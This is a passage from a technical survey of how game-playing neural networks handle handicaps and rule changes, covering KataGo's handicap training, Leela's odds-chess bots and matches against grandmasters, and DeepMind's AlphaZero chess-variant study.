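Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing while it still had useful moves outside its secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. In some seki positions, where passing is correct, the rule forced KataGo to make a losing move. A later adversary won by making KataGo misjudge large ring-shaped groups, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. That weakness was unrelated to scoring.

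### KataGo's networks in 2026

Volunteers have continued to train KataGo since November 2020. By July 2026, they had contributed more than 95 million training games, according to KataGo's training site, compared with 4.2 million in the first run. The project had released 944 networks, and each still handled many rules and board sizes with one set of weights. In April 2026, a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo provided a very strong large network, which the project then began using for self-play.

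That summer, KataGo also introduced networks based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The Go analysis service AI Sensei announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had switched to the strongest of them, and reported better analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Its comparison doesn't cover unusual komi or rules.

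Researchers who use KataGo as a reference now treat the rules as an ordinary setting. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) took positions from amateur games on KGS and used KataGo to find the best move under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, whatever rules the players had used. KataGo's 400-simulation search chose the same move as its policy alone in 74.0 percent of positions and the same move as the human player in 39.5 percent.

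## Handicap games in Go and chess, 2019 to 2026

A handicap leaves the written win condition alone, apart from the lower komi that usually goes with it in Go. White still has to finish ahead on points or checkmate the king. A value network is unprepared for such a game all the same, because it learned from games between equals. If $\pi$ stands for the program's own way of playing, the network estimates

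$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,\pi,\pi]$$

which is the average result $z$ when both sides play like that from position $s$. A player who gives a handicap needs $\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,\pi,\sigma]$ instead, where $\sigma$ is the way a weaker opponent plays.

The best move against an equal opponent can differ from the best move against a weaker one. Suppose White is far behind and can choose between a solid move and a messy one. Against an equal, the solid move wins 0.4 percent of games and the messy one 0.3 percent. Against a weaker opponent, the solid move wins 10 percent and the messy one 30 percent. A network that perfectly predicted results between equals would still rank the solid move first, and a longer search would not change that.

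Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely against anyone and exploiting a particular opponent. A player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Against someone who picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter, but it would be a terrible strategy against a good player.

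In Go, even a small handicap puts White far behind. In *Table*, antti (2020) estimated the komi at which KataGo rates each handicap as even, finding 21.5 points for two stones, 51.5 for four and 122.5 for nine. The larger figures are less reliable. With nine stones and no komi, KataGo put White 110.7 points behind, but it still rated Black ahead when antti gave White a komi of 110. At such large deficits, all of White's moves have win rates close to zero, a problem that dynamic komi addressed in programs with rollouts.

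### Points as a second goal

KataGo's first remedy is to make the search care about the margin as well as the result. Wu gives a game that ends with a margin of $x$ points, after komi, the utility

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. The second is a bonus for points, where $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ sets how much points matter. Wu used $c=0.5$ for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, the program sets $x_0$ to the average score that the network predicts for the current position.

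The arctangent curve is steepest at $x_0$ and flattens on both sides. On a full-size board with $c=0.4$, one point near the centre of the curve is worth about 0.013, equivalent to two thirds of a percentage point of win rate. A gain of 19 points is worth 0.2, and no gain can be worth more than 0.4. SAI's developers rejected expected score as a goal because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a likely narrow one, and the flattening of the curve limits this problem.

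Suppose White is 30 points behind, so $x_0=-30$, and the network predicts the following for two moves:

| | Win rate | Average score | Standard deviation | Win term | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3.1% | −28 | 15 | −0.938 | +0.019 | −0.919 |
| Move B | 2.9% | −34 | 18 | −0.942 | −0.036 | −0.978 |

The win terms differ by 0.004, a gap that the network's errors can easily hide from a search. With the score terms, the gap is 0.059, about 15 times as large. KataGo calculates the score term by averaging the curve over a normal distribution with the predicted mean and standard deviation. Without recentring, $x_0$ would stay at zero, and a point would be worth less than a third as much to a player who is 30 points behind.

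The bonus gives the search a goal, but in a handicap game it can be the wrong one. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu describes a choice between a move X, which leads to a nearly certain loss by 4 points, and a complicated move Y, which loses by 20 on average but sometimes wins. With $x_0=-20$ and $c=0.4$, X has a total utility of −0.82, which Y beats only if its win rate is above about 9 percent. Y might well win far more often than that against a weaker opponent, but if the network estimates its chance against an equal opponent at 5 percent, the search will choose X.

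Over a whole game, the win term still seems to have dominated. According to the release notes for KataGo 1.3, older networks estimated that Black was 20 points ahead after receiving one extra stone, although the stone is worth only about 14. The side that was behind gave up the other 6 points, on average, through risks it later took against an equal opponent to turn the game around. Wu's matches were all played at the normal komi, so they don't show how much the bonus helps in handicap games.

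### Many playouts against few

In 5 percent of the games in the first KataGo run, Black could get extra moves at the start, up to three on a full-size board. In nine out of ten of these handicap games, the program adjusted the komi to compensate for the extra moves. The two players were always equally strong, so the network learned what handicap positions look like but not how a weaker opponent goes wrong in them.

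In January 2020 Wu, writing as lightvector, announced a kind of handicap training in *KataGo new run*. In a small share of the new self-play games, one side searched with many playouts (KataGo's word for simulations) and the other with few. The side with more playouts started at a disadvantage, either from handicap stones or from a large komi against it. A new input indicated which side the network was evaluating for.

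The network could learn from game results that the side marked as stronger wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially in complicated positions. The stronger side's policy then becomes more aggressive. The weaker side is also trying to win and never plays badly on purpose, so it learns solid moves that limit complications. Both sides adapt to each other during training.

During a handicap game, KataGo searches the same number of playouts for both colours. It sets the input to "stronger" for White's moves and "weaker" for Black's, then uses the resulting policy, win rates and scores in its usual search. According to Wu, the main difference is the goal. White heads for positions that would favour White if a strong player and a weak one finished the game, not just for a blunder on the next move. Black heads for positions that are safe against a stronger player.

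Earlier KataGo networks, like others trained purely by self-play, opened high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points. The new network didn't, although it still tended to play those invasions in even games. Wu guessed that the invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game too easy for the weaker player. One forum member admired a seven-stone game in which he thought Black, a better player than he was, lost points gradually without making any horrible mistakes, but another member pointed out that two of Black's moves were blunders.

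This is conditioning, the method KataGo already used for komi and rules, with the players' relative strength as the extra input. As with those inputs, networks from before the change could not use it because they had never received it in training. Wu confirmed that the feature worked only with networks from the new run. KataGo 1.3 offered it to users as a setting called playoutDoublingAdvantage, which counts doublings, so a value of 2 stands for four times as many playouts. Since version 1.3.4, KataGo also uses a negative value by default when it receives handicap stones.

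Wu posted sample games but no match against the older networks, so the evidence for greater strength is weak. The training opponent is the same network with less search, which Wu expected to play at a high amateur dan level or better. It makes mistakes because it doesn't read far enough ahead. Human players do that too, but they also misjudge whole positions that KataGo would evaluate correctly with almost no search, and nothing in this training teaches the network to exploit those misjudgments.

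### Lee Sedol against HanDol

A month before Wu's announcement, Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN Entertainment. HanDol had beaten five of the country's best players in January 2019. Lee received a two-stone handicap in the first and third games and played the second without one (The Korea Times, 2021, *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game*). He won the first and lost the other two.

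Lee's two-stone handicap was smaller than normal because White received a komi of 7.5 points instead of the usual half point, as members noted in the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019). By antti's figures, two stones are worth 21.5 points, so Lee began about 14 points ahead, roughly the value of one move.

HanDol lost the first game in 92 moves, after what CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019) calls an early mistake. In *Human vs AI handicap go*, a mailing-list discussion, Smith (2019) says HanDol did not see that Lee could capture some stones with a net, a loose enclosure, after a direct chase had failed. He thought professionals would very rarely miss this. The mistake wasn't for lack of computing power, since Uberdude reported in the forum thread that HanDol had run 2 million playouts on Lee's move 78.

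In the third game HanDol again misread the first corner fight, evaluating Lee's stones as lost when he could save them. It drew level by around move 100 and won after 180 moves. Lee said afterwards that he found it hard to accept HanDol as really strong at handicap Go, and that one of his junior colleagues could probably have won the third game.

Misreading a capture is an ordinary tactical error that could have happened at any handicap, but HanDol may also have failed because it had learned only from even games. Smith wondered whether it had evaluated its position as losing and then played badly, which would fit the second explanation. Two handicap games with no second program for comparison can't separate the two explanations. They do show that a program which beat top professionals in even games could not reliably beat one of them when it gave a handicap of a single move.

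### Contempt in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, so a losing program can't play for a smaller loss. In the same mailing-list discussion, Smith asked whether Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) could play well at material odds. Todd Freitag answered that its older networks were tough opponents but recent ones weren't, perhaps because they resigned lost positions in training and so never learned to play them. Smith suggested giving the losing side more time or a larger search during training, which is close to what KataGo's developer announced a few weeks later.

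The Lc0 developers first tried a less demanding method, a setting that chess programmers call contempt. It makes a program treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and was traditionally used to avoid early draws. Version 0.30 of Lc0 can adjust the outcome probabilities to the players' strength, and it takes contempt as a rating difference. For a game at knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and a contempt of 250. The search then works as if a 2700 player were facing a 2450 player, who would score about 19 percent from the normal starting position.

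Lc0 is much stronger than a 2700-rated player, so these numbers understate the real gap to a human opponent. This probably helps, because with the true gap almost every position would count as a likely win, and the moves would again get nearly the same score, this time near the top of the scale.

Contempt lets the search value a position for the difficulties it poses to the opponent. The grandmaster Sadler writes that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than creating and keeping tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position, for example by giving up more pawns, to get any winning chances. A search that assumes correct replies would reject those sacrifices.

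But the policy stays the same, and so does what the network has learned about normal chess positions. The developers got reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poor play with a bishop missing. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the regular networks "seemed to hallucinate" the missing bishops and failed to account for the resulting pawn weaknesses. In ordinary games, a bishop rarely disappears while all the pawns are on their starting squares, so the networks had very little to learn such positions from, and adjusting the output probabilities cannot correct this.

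### Networks trained for odds

In 2024, volunteers around the project began fine-tuning existing Lc0 networks for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes the training data as knight-odds games between the contempt version of Lc0 and an engine that imitates strong human players. Unlike in KataGo's method, the weaker side plays like a human, and the network starts from weights already trained on chess.

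The new network no longer needed contempt, because its evaluations accounted for the difficulty of a position. It also found reasonable moves with a smaller search and played much better with several pieces missing.

The Lc0 network's weights now encode the assumption that White will outplay Black, because White was the stronger side in all the training games. When the program gives odds with the black pieces, the developers have to use a special version of Lc0 that swaps the colours before each evaluation. KataGo's network can take either role because an input indicates which side is stronger.

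In Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman, the grandmaster who selects the networks and tunes the settings, explains that the bots also play as if the human were good enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. They therefore often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. That may be a fair result against a strong grandmaster, but the bot would probably have won if it had played on against a much weaker player.

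The network trained for knight odds worked well enough at other odds that the developers used it in all four of their odds bots on the chess site Lichess. By late 2025, a single network by the volunteer marcus98 handled knight, bishop and rook odds, as well as knight odds from shuffled starting positions. It was a year old, and nobody had managed to train a better one for rook odds. Queen odds used a separate network.

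### Matches against grandmasters

Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of the first two official matches, and Marcogio9 reports an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman posted the later results on TalkChess. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's account in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Kaufman (2025) reports Hikaru Nakamura's games in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. A time control of 3+2 means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move.

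| Date | Opponent | Odds | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
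| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |

Only the match against Navara used a regular network with contempt. Liang had almost the same rating as Navara, so their results are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In the 3+2 games, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. The developers attribute the improvement to the new network. It surely explains much of the difference, but the matches were short, the opponents differed, and the bot changed in other ways during the nine months between them.

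The result against Caruana, then second in the official world rankings, is remarkable given earlier results. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier record against grandmasters at knight odds and a 15+10 time control was that of the program Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

More time helps the human a great deal. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had an hour per game while Leela moved almost instantly, and he won the first two games. After the first day the developers raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and from then on Leela won more games than it lost. Kaufman said the improvement could be a coincidence, which is quite possible with only five games.

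The largest test at slow time controls took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players at the Jerusalem chess club met the bots at 90+30, with prize money for wins and draws. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating was 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master, the title below international master. Leela played up to 12 games at once, at blitz speed. Kaufman checked the humans' moves with Stockfish and found that nobody won with accuracy below 97 percent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

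In blitz, the same rook-odds bot had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 since February 2025 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. The first rook-odds bot, introduced in February 2024, used a regular network, and its developers expected it to perform between 2300 and 2500 in rapid chess (Lc0, 2024). The two figures aren't directly comparable because rapid games give the human more time, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

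In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a plus score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave its queen for a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that three grandmasters failed at the original time limit, and Kaufman then added a second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost on his first day but won the prize with a total of 20 to 14. No one else broke even at the slower limit in more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters. The international master Felix Xie came closest, with 25 to 32.

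This bot used a network trained for rook odds, so its results are an example of zero-shot transfer between handicaps. A second challenge began on 21 March 2026, with Leela giving both knights. Kaufman considers that a slightly larger handicap, but the two-knight bot has a dedicated network, and its earlier results against humans were almost as good.

Many of the online results come from games in which nobody controlled who played or how seriously. The Jerusalem tournament was stricter, with a fixed field and prize money that gave players a reason to try. Players in the open challenges could stop when they liked and gained experience as they played. The bots' hardware and settings also changed over that time, for example between Nakamura's two matches. The results establish that the bots are very strong at odds, but they do not show which of the changes made them so.

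### Tests with a fixed opponent

Kaufman also tested the bots against programs trained to imitate human play. He found the bots far better at giving odds than any normal engine, and saw little difference between giving odds to a 2500-rated human and to an imitation of the same strength, though he published no scores. He disagreed with another forum member's suggestion that the bots' tricks would probably fail against other engines, since avoiding even exchanges makes sense against any opponent. A player behind by 9 to 8 in material is better off than one behind by 5 to 4.

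*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports numerical results for a change to the search. Without this change, the odds bots improved with more search only up to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds, and then got worse. In a long search, the visits at the opponent's turns concentrate on the best replies, so the program chooses moves as if the opponent will find all of them. It then plays more like a normal strong engine, which is bad at odds games.

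Joshi's remedy treats the two sides differently inside the tree. At the program's own turns, the search selects moves as before. At the opponent's turns, it does so only until the position has a set number of visits, $N_{\text{scl}}$. From then on it freezes the distribution and picks each reply $a$ at random with probability

$$\frac{N_{\text{scl}}(s,a)}{N_{\text{scl}}}$$

where $N_{\text{scl}}(s,a)$ is the number of visits the reply had at that moment. Suppose the limit is 10, and the opponent's three replies have 6, 3 and 1 visits when it is reached. Deeper search then shows that they are worth +0.2, +0.1 and −0.9 to the program. An ordinary search would send nearly all further visits to the third reply, and the value of the position would sink towards −0.9. With frozen visits, it settles at

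$$0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.06$$

The program now assigns a 10% probability to the opponent finding the refutation. It can still use the extra search to improve its own moves.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
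| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The ordinary search wins fewer games at 20,000 positions than at 800, as the explanation predicts, while the new search keeps improving. Using a fixed opponent rules out most of the doubts about the public matches, but the size of the gain might differ against other opponents. Joshi estimates the gain against humans online at about 150 Elo points.

KataGo's developer and the Lc0 volunteers had modeled the weaker opponent by training the network, while Joshi modeled it in the search code, where a user can adjust it with one number. The two methods work well together. At the end of 2025, Kaufman reported that the rook-odds bot was still improving rapidly through better search, although its network had not changed for a year.

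## Chess variants trained from scratch, 2020 onward

Leela's odds games start from an unequal position but follow the normal rules of chess, whereas Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind changed the rules. Working with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, they wanted to know whether small changes would reduce the number of draws and the importance of memorised openings. They trained a separate AlphaZero network from random weights for each of nine variants and for classical chess. They published a shorter journal version of the paper, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, in 2022.

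### Eight new sets of moves and one new way to win

Eight of the variants change which moves are legal:

| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Neither side may castle (move king and rook together to shelter the king) |
| No-castling (10) | Neither side may castle during the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns lose their initial two-square move |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere |
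| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their starting rank or the next one |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step back one square, as far as their starting rank |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces |

The remaining variant, stalemate=win, makes stalemate a win for the side that forces it. This rule is older than the modern one, since stalemate was also a win in shatranj, an early ancestor of chess.

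All ten networks trained for a million steps on batches of 4,096 positions, with 800 simulations per move in self-play. Each finished program then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To avoid nearly identical games, the program picked each of the first 20 moves (ten by each side) at random, with probability proportional to the move's visit count in the search. If all ten networks learned their games equally well, any differences between their results should come from the rules.

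### Draws and White's advantage

White's score in this table is the share of games White won plus half the share it drew. The last column gives the estimated number of plausible 20-move openings.

| Variant | End of training | 1 second | 1 minute | Openings (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 54.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 2.58 |
| No-castling | 55.7% | 53.3% | 51.3% | 1.02 |
| No-castling (10) | 52.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 1.40 |
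| Pawn one square | 53.5% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 82,400 |
| Torpedo | 57.0% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 1.30 |
| Semi-torpedo | 54.7% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 54.5 |
| Pawn-back | 53.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 107 |
| Pawn-sideways | 54.8% | 52.8% | 50.5% | 685 |
| Self-capture | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 1.36 |
| Stalemate=win | 54.9% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 3.97 |

Torpedo chess gives White the largest advantage. In most of the other variants, White's one-minute score differs from its classical score by only a few tenths of a percentage point, which could easily be chance in 1,000 games. Every variant had more draws at one minute than at one second, so all of them may be drawn with perfect play, as most experts believe classical chess is.

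The torpedo, semi-torpedo, no-castling and stalemate=win variants had fewer draws than classical chess in both fast and slow games. For each of them, Tomašev and colleagues put the probability of a lower true draw rate at 99.9 percent or more in fast games and at least 87 percent in slow ones. Pawn one square and pawn-back had the most draws. In pawn-back, a pawn can return to guard a square it has left, which helps the defender more than the attacker.

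Games between humans could have very different draw rates, because players have no prepared openings for a new variant. In January 2020, 89 percent of the games at a no-castling tournament in Chennai had a winner.

The programs used most of the new moves often. Sideways pawn moves occurred in 99.6 percent of the fast pawn-sideways games and made up 11.4 percent of all moves. Backward pawn moves occurred in 96.3 percent of pawn-back games, and torpedo moves in 94 percent of torpedo games. Self-captures were rarer. They occurred in 52.5 percent of games, and 86.9 percent of self-captures gave up a pawn.

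### When stalemate wins

In the stalemate=win variant, 37.2 percent of decisive fast games and 31 percent of decisive slow games ended in stalemate. Both figures exaggerate the effect of the rule, because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. A king and queen, for example, can either checkmate or stalemate a lone king. Training rewarded both results equally and gave no bonus for a quick win, so nothing in training favored checkmate.

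The draw rate is a better measure. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports 2.4 percent fewer draws than in classical chess at one second per move, and 0.8 percent fewer at one minute. Kramnik had expected a bigger change. The rule turns some basic endings from draws into wins, including many with king and pawn against king. He concluded that the weaker side can usually avoid these endings earlier in the game.

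That works only if the defender accounts for the new rule. The retrained network did, but a classical network would still rate such endings as draws. The small change in draws between retrained opponents therefore doesn't mean the classical network could play this variant well. Changing the value of a draw, as Lc0 allows, wouldn't solve the problem, because Lc0's draw probability doesn't separate stalemates from other draws.

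### New opening habits

The opening counts in the table come from the policy networks alone, without search. Tomašev and colleagues sampled 10,000 sequences of 20 moves from each policy and estimated the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s})\log p(\mathbf{s})$$

where $p(\mathbf{s})$ is the probability of the sequence $\mathbf{s}$. The number of plausible openings is then $e^H$. In classical chess, $H$ is 28.58, equivalent to about 4.2 equally likely choices at every turn. Pawn one square has about 7 choices per turn, although it has fewer legal moves. A player choosing at random from all legal classical moves would have about 26.

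Much of the difference between classical and no-castling chess comes from the Berlin Defence, a solid opening that the classical network strongly favours when White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares. White's main reply involves castling, so that line is unavailable in no-castling chess. After the same first move, the no-castling network has about 40 times as many plausible continuations as the classical one.

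The ban on castling also affects moves that seem unrelated to it. In one of the Chennai games, White developed a knight to f3 on the fourth move, a natural choice in classical chess. AlphaZero rated it imprecise because White might need that square for a pawn that shelters the king.

To compare two policies, Tomašev and colleagues sampled openings from one policy, $p$, and measured how much less likely the other policy, $q$, was to play them:

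$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s}\sim p}\left[\log p(\mathbf{s})-\log q(\mathbf{s})\right]$$

With the classical network as $q$, the result was 2.50 for stalemate=win, 13.19 for no-castling and 20.28 for pawn one square. A value of 2.50 means that the classical policy was typically 12 times less likely than the stalemate=win policy to play a given stalemate=win opening, a difference of only about 13 percent per move over 20 moves. Two separately trained classical networks would also differ somewhat. The study includes no such pair, so the new rule may account for little of the 2.50.

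They also estimated how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider in each variant. If the classical policy is split evenly between moves A and B, and the variant's between B and C, a player who combined the two would consider three moves instead of two, so the classical player needs one extra. In pawn one square, the variant's policy gives 60 percent of its probability to four quiet first moves that together get only 13 percent from the classical policy. In torpedo chess, it gives 66 percent to advancing the queen's pawn two squares, which is also the classical network's most probable first move.

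Openings alone are a poor predictor of how well a network would play under a new rule. In the opening, the stalemate=win policy is the closest to the classical one, but the rule mainly affects the endgame.

### What the pieces are worth

The clearest evidence that a rule change spreads through a network's judgements comes from the estimated piece values. Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the fast games of each variant:

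$$g_w(s)=\tanh\left(w_0+\sum_i w_i d_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of extra pieces of type $i$ that a player has, and the weights $w_i$ are chosen so that $g_w$ predicts the result of the game as well as possible. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives values in pawns:

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
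| No-castling (10) | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Pawn-sideways changes only how pawns move, but the value of a knight drops from about three pawns to less than two. Part of the drop occurs because piece values are measured in pawns, and a more mobile pawn is worth more. But the other pieces' values also change relative to one another, with a queen worth about 1.7 rooks in classical chess and almost 2 in pawn-sideways.

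In pawn-sideways chess, rooks lose the largest share of their value, perhaps because a pawn close to promotion can step out of a rook's path. Kramnik gives an endgame position in which White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a rook. White would lose this position in classical chess but wins it in pawn-sideways, because the pawn keeps changing files until the rook can't stop it.

Trading a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn of material at classical piece values, but gains 0.2 of a pawn at pawn-sideways values. AlphaZero often made such trades in pawn-sideways chess. A value network trained on classical chess would probably rate these trades as bad, even though they need no sideways move.

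Changing only the win condition also seems to affect piece values. In stalemate=win, the rook falls from its classical value of 5.63 to 4.76 and the queen falls to 8.96, possibly because an extra pawn now wins more endings. These estimates are rough, since they have no margins of error and the classical rook value is above the 4.5 to 5.5 that human players usually give. The large changes in torpedo and pawn-sideways are convincing, but differences of a few tenths of a pawn may not be meaningful.

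An older experiment supports the general finding. In *Learning of Piece Values for Chess Variants* (2008), Droste and Fürnkranz had programs learn piece values for crazyhouse, suicide chess and atomic chess by playing against themselves. The learned values differed greatly from the standard ones and generally performed better than those programmers had used for these variants.

### No test of the old network

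Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge an "absence of baselines" for judging each network's strength. The variants had no established programs to test the networks against, so the researchers relied on Kramnik's assessment of the games. They assumed that the networks were about equally strong because the rule changes were small, but allowed that some might benefit from further tuning. The assumption matters most for pawn-sideways, which Kramnik called the most "alien" of the variants. If a million training steps were enough to master classical chess but not pawn-sideways, some of the differences in draws and piece values would reflect weaker play.

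The classical network also never plays under a variant's rules in the study's main experiments or appendices. The comparison of opening moves applies the network's policy to positions from the variants, but only to list candidate moves. One game in the appendices combines torpedo pawns with a ban on castling. The game's title suggests that a network was trained for that combination, but the paper doesn't say so.

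The study therefore shows that training a new network works for all nine variants, but not that it was necessary. A match between the classical network and a retrained one, both searching under the new rules, would have measured how much strength the old weights lose. The classical weights should have fitted without changing the network's design, since the board and pieces are the same and AlphaZero's move outputs already cover nearly all of the new moves. Weights could not be transferred this way between chess and Go, because engineers design different input and output layers for each game, as *Learning to Play* points out.

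Starting from random weights suited Kramnik's question. He wanted to see how strong players would approach each variant without patterns of play carried over from classical chess, and a network that started with weights trained on classical chess might have kept some of those patterns.

### The price of a new network

DeepMind had enough computing power for ten separate training runs. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues had used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate self-play games and another 64 to train the networks, and each run lasted 700,000 steps. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* started from the same hardware setup and trained each of its ten networks for a million steps, which in total was about 14 times as many steps as AlphaZero's original chess run.

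The study does not report total compute, but its settings allow an estimate of the amount of self-play. Each network trained on a million batches of 4,096 positions, or about 4.1 billion examples. Training used an average of 0.12 examples per self-play position, which implies about 34 billion positions per network. At 800 simulations per position, that is about 27 trillion simulations for one variant.

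Teams with less hardware have reduced computation by starting from human games. CrazyAra, an engine from the Technical University of Darmstadt, plays crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes the first version, which trained on 569,537 human games in a day and a half. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) then used self-play to continue training a network that had learned from human games. Generating a million self-play games took 18 days on three graphics cards.

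After 54 GPU-days of self-play, CrazyAra won 61 games, drew 3 and lost 36 against a version of Stockfish adapted for chess variants. Czech estimates that DeepMind's main Go run took about 41 chip-years. The comparison is inexact because the games and chips differ, and because CrazyAra skipped the early phase of self-play, when a network with random weights plays random moves.

### One network for three win conditions

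Czech also tested whether one network could learn three variants that have the same legal moves as classical chess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces at the start, King of the Hill adds a win for moving the king to one of the four central squares, and Three-check adds a win for giving check three times. Czech fed the variant as an input into every block of layers so that the information would not get lost. This conditioned the network on the win condition, as KataGo does with komi and rules.

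He trained one network on human games from all three variants and compared it with three separate networks. "Move" in the table is how often the network's top choice matched the human player's move, and "winner" is how often it predicted the right winner, leaving out draws.

| Variant | | Separate network | Joint network, best version for this variant | Joint network, one version for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
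| Chess960 | Move | 51.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| | Winner | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| King of the Hill | Move | 50.9% | 51.8% | 32.5% |
| | Winner | 65.9% | 66.4% | 51.2% |
| Three-check | Move | 55.9% | 57.0% | 36.7% |
| | Winner | 70.0% | 70.4% | 63.7% |

The joint network at its best slightly outperformed the separate ones in every variant, so games from one variant helped with the others. But it reached its best results at different points in training for different variants. The version that was best at Chess960 predicted the winner of King of the Hill games little better than chance. Czech found that the network kept switching between solutions for different variants instead of settling on one that worked for all three.

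KataGo learned many rule sets in a single network, so it is too early to rule out that one network can learn several ways to win, although most of KataGo's rule changes are much smaller than a new way to win. A network can switch back and forth like this when it trains on long stretches of one task at a time, but Czech describes the data as mixed, so the cause is unclear. He concluded that learning many variants in one network by self-play would be difficult, but that starting from a network for a similar variant might help when training data is limited.

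Later versions of the software come as CrazyAra, ClassicAra (for standard chess) and MultiAra (for other variants). According to the forum announcement *CrazyAra, ClassicAra, MultiAra 0.9.5 release*, ClassicAra's network has a new input format. The older chess network still works because the program identifies the input format from the network's name.

### Small projects and Fairy-Stockfish

Engineers still usually train a separate network for each variant, and small budgets limit how strong these networks become. Ivarsson, Leesment, Muusha and their co-authors trained a small network by self-play for antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. The network was competitive against intermediate players but not stronger ones, and they found that more training would have improved it.

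In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the surrounding pieces, except pawns. Andersson, Hammerlid and colleagues (2025) report in *A Self-Trained Engine for Atomic Chess* that their AlphaZero-style network improved when it had enough time to train. Another atomic chess project trained an engine on about 450,000 self-play games, using rented cloud computers for roughly 150 hours. The engine reached a Lichess rating of 1,729, in the top tenth of players there but far below the best engines.

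Anyone who wants to play the DeepMind variants can use Fairy-Stockfish, a free engine based on Stockfish that supports many kinds of chess. It evaluates positions with small neural networks and uses a conventional chess search instead of AlphaZero's. Sadler (2025), in *Chess variants! Thousands of ’em!*, explains how to set it up for torpedo and pawn-sideways. The user selects the rules with one setting and loads that variant's network file with another.

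## Reusing a trained network under new rules, 2021 to 2026

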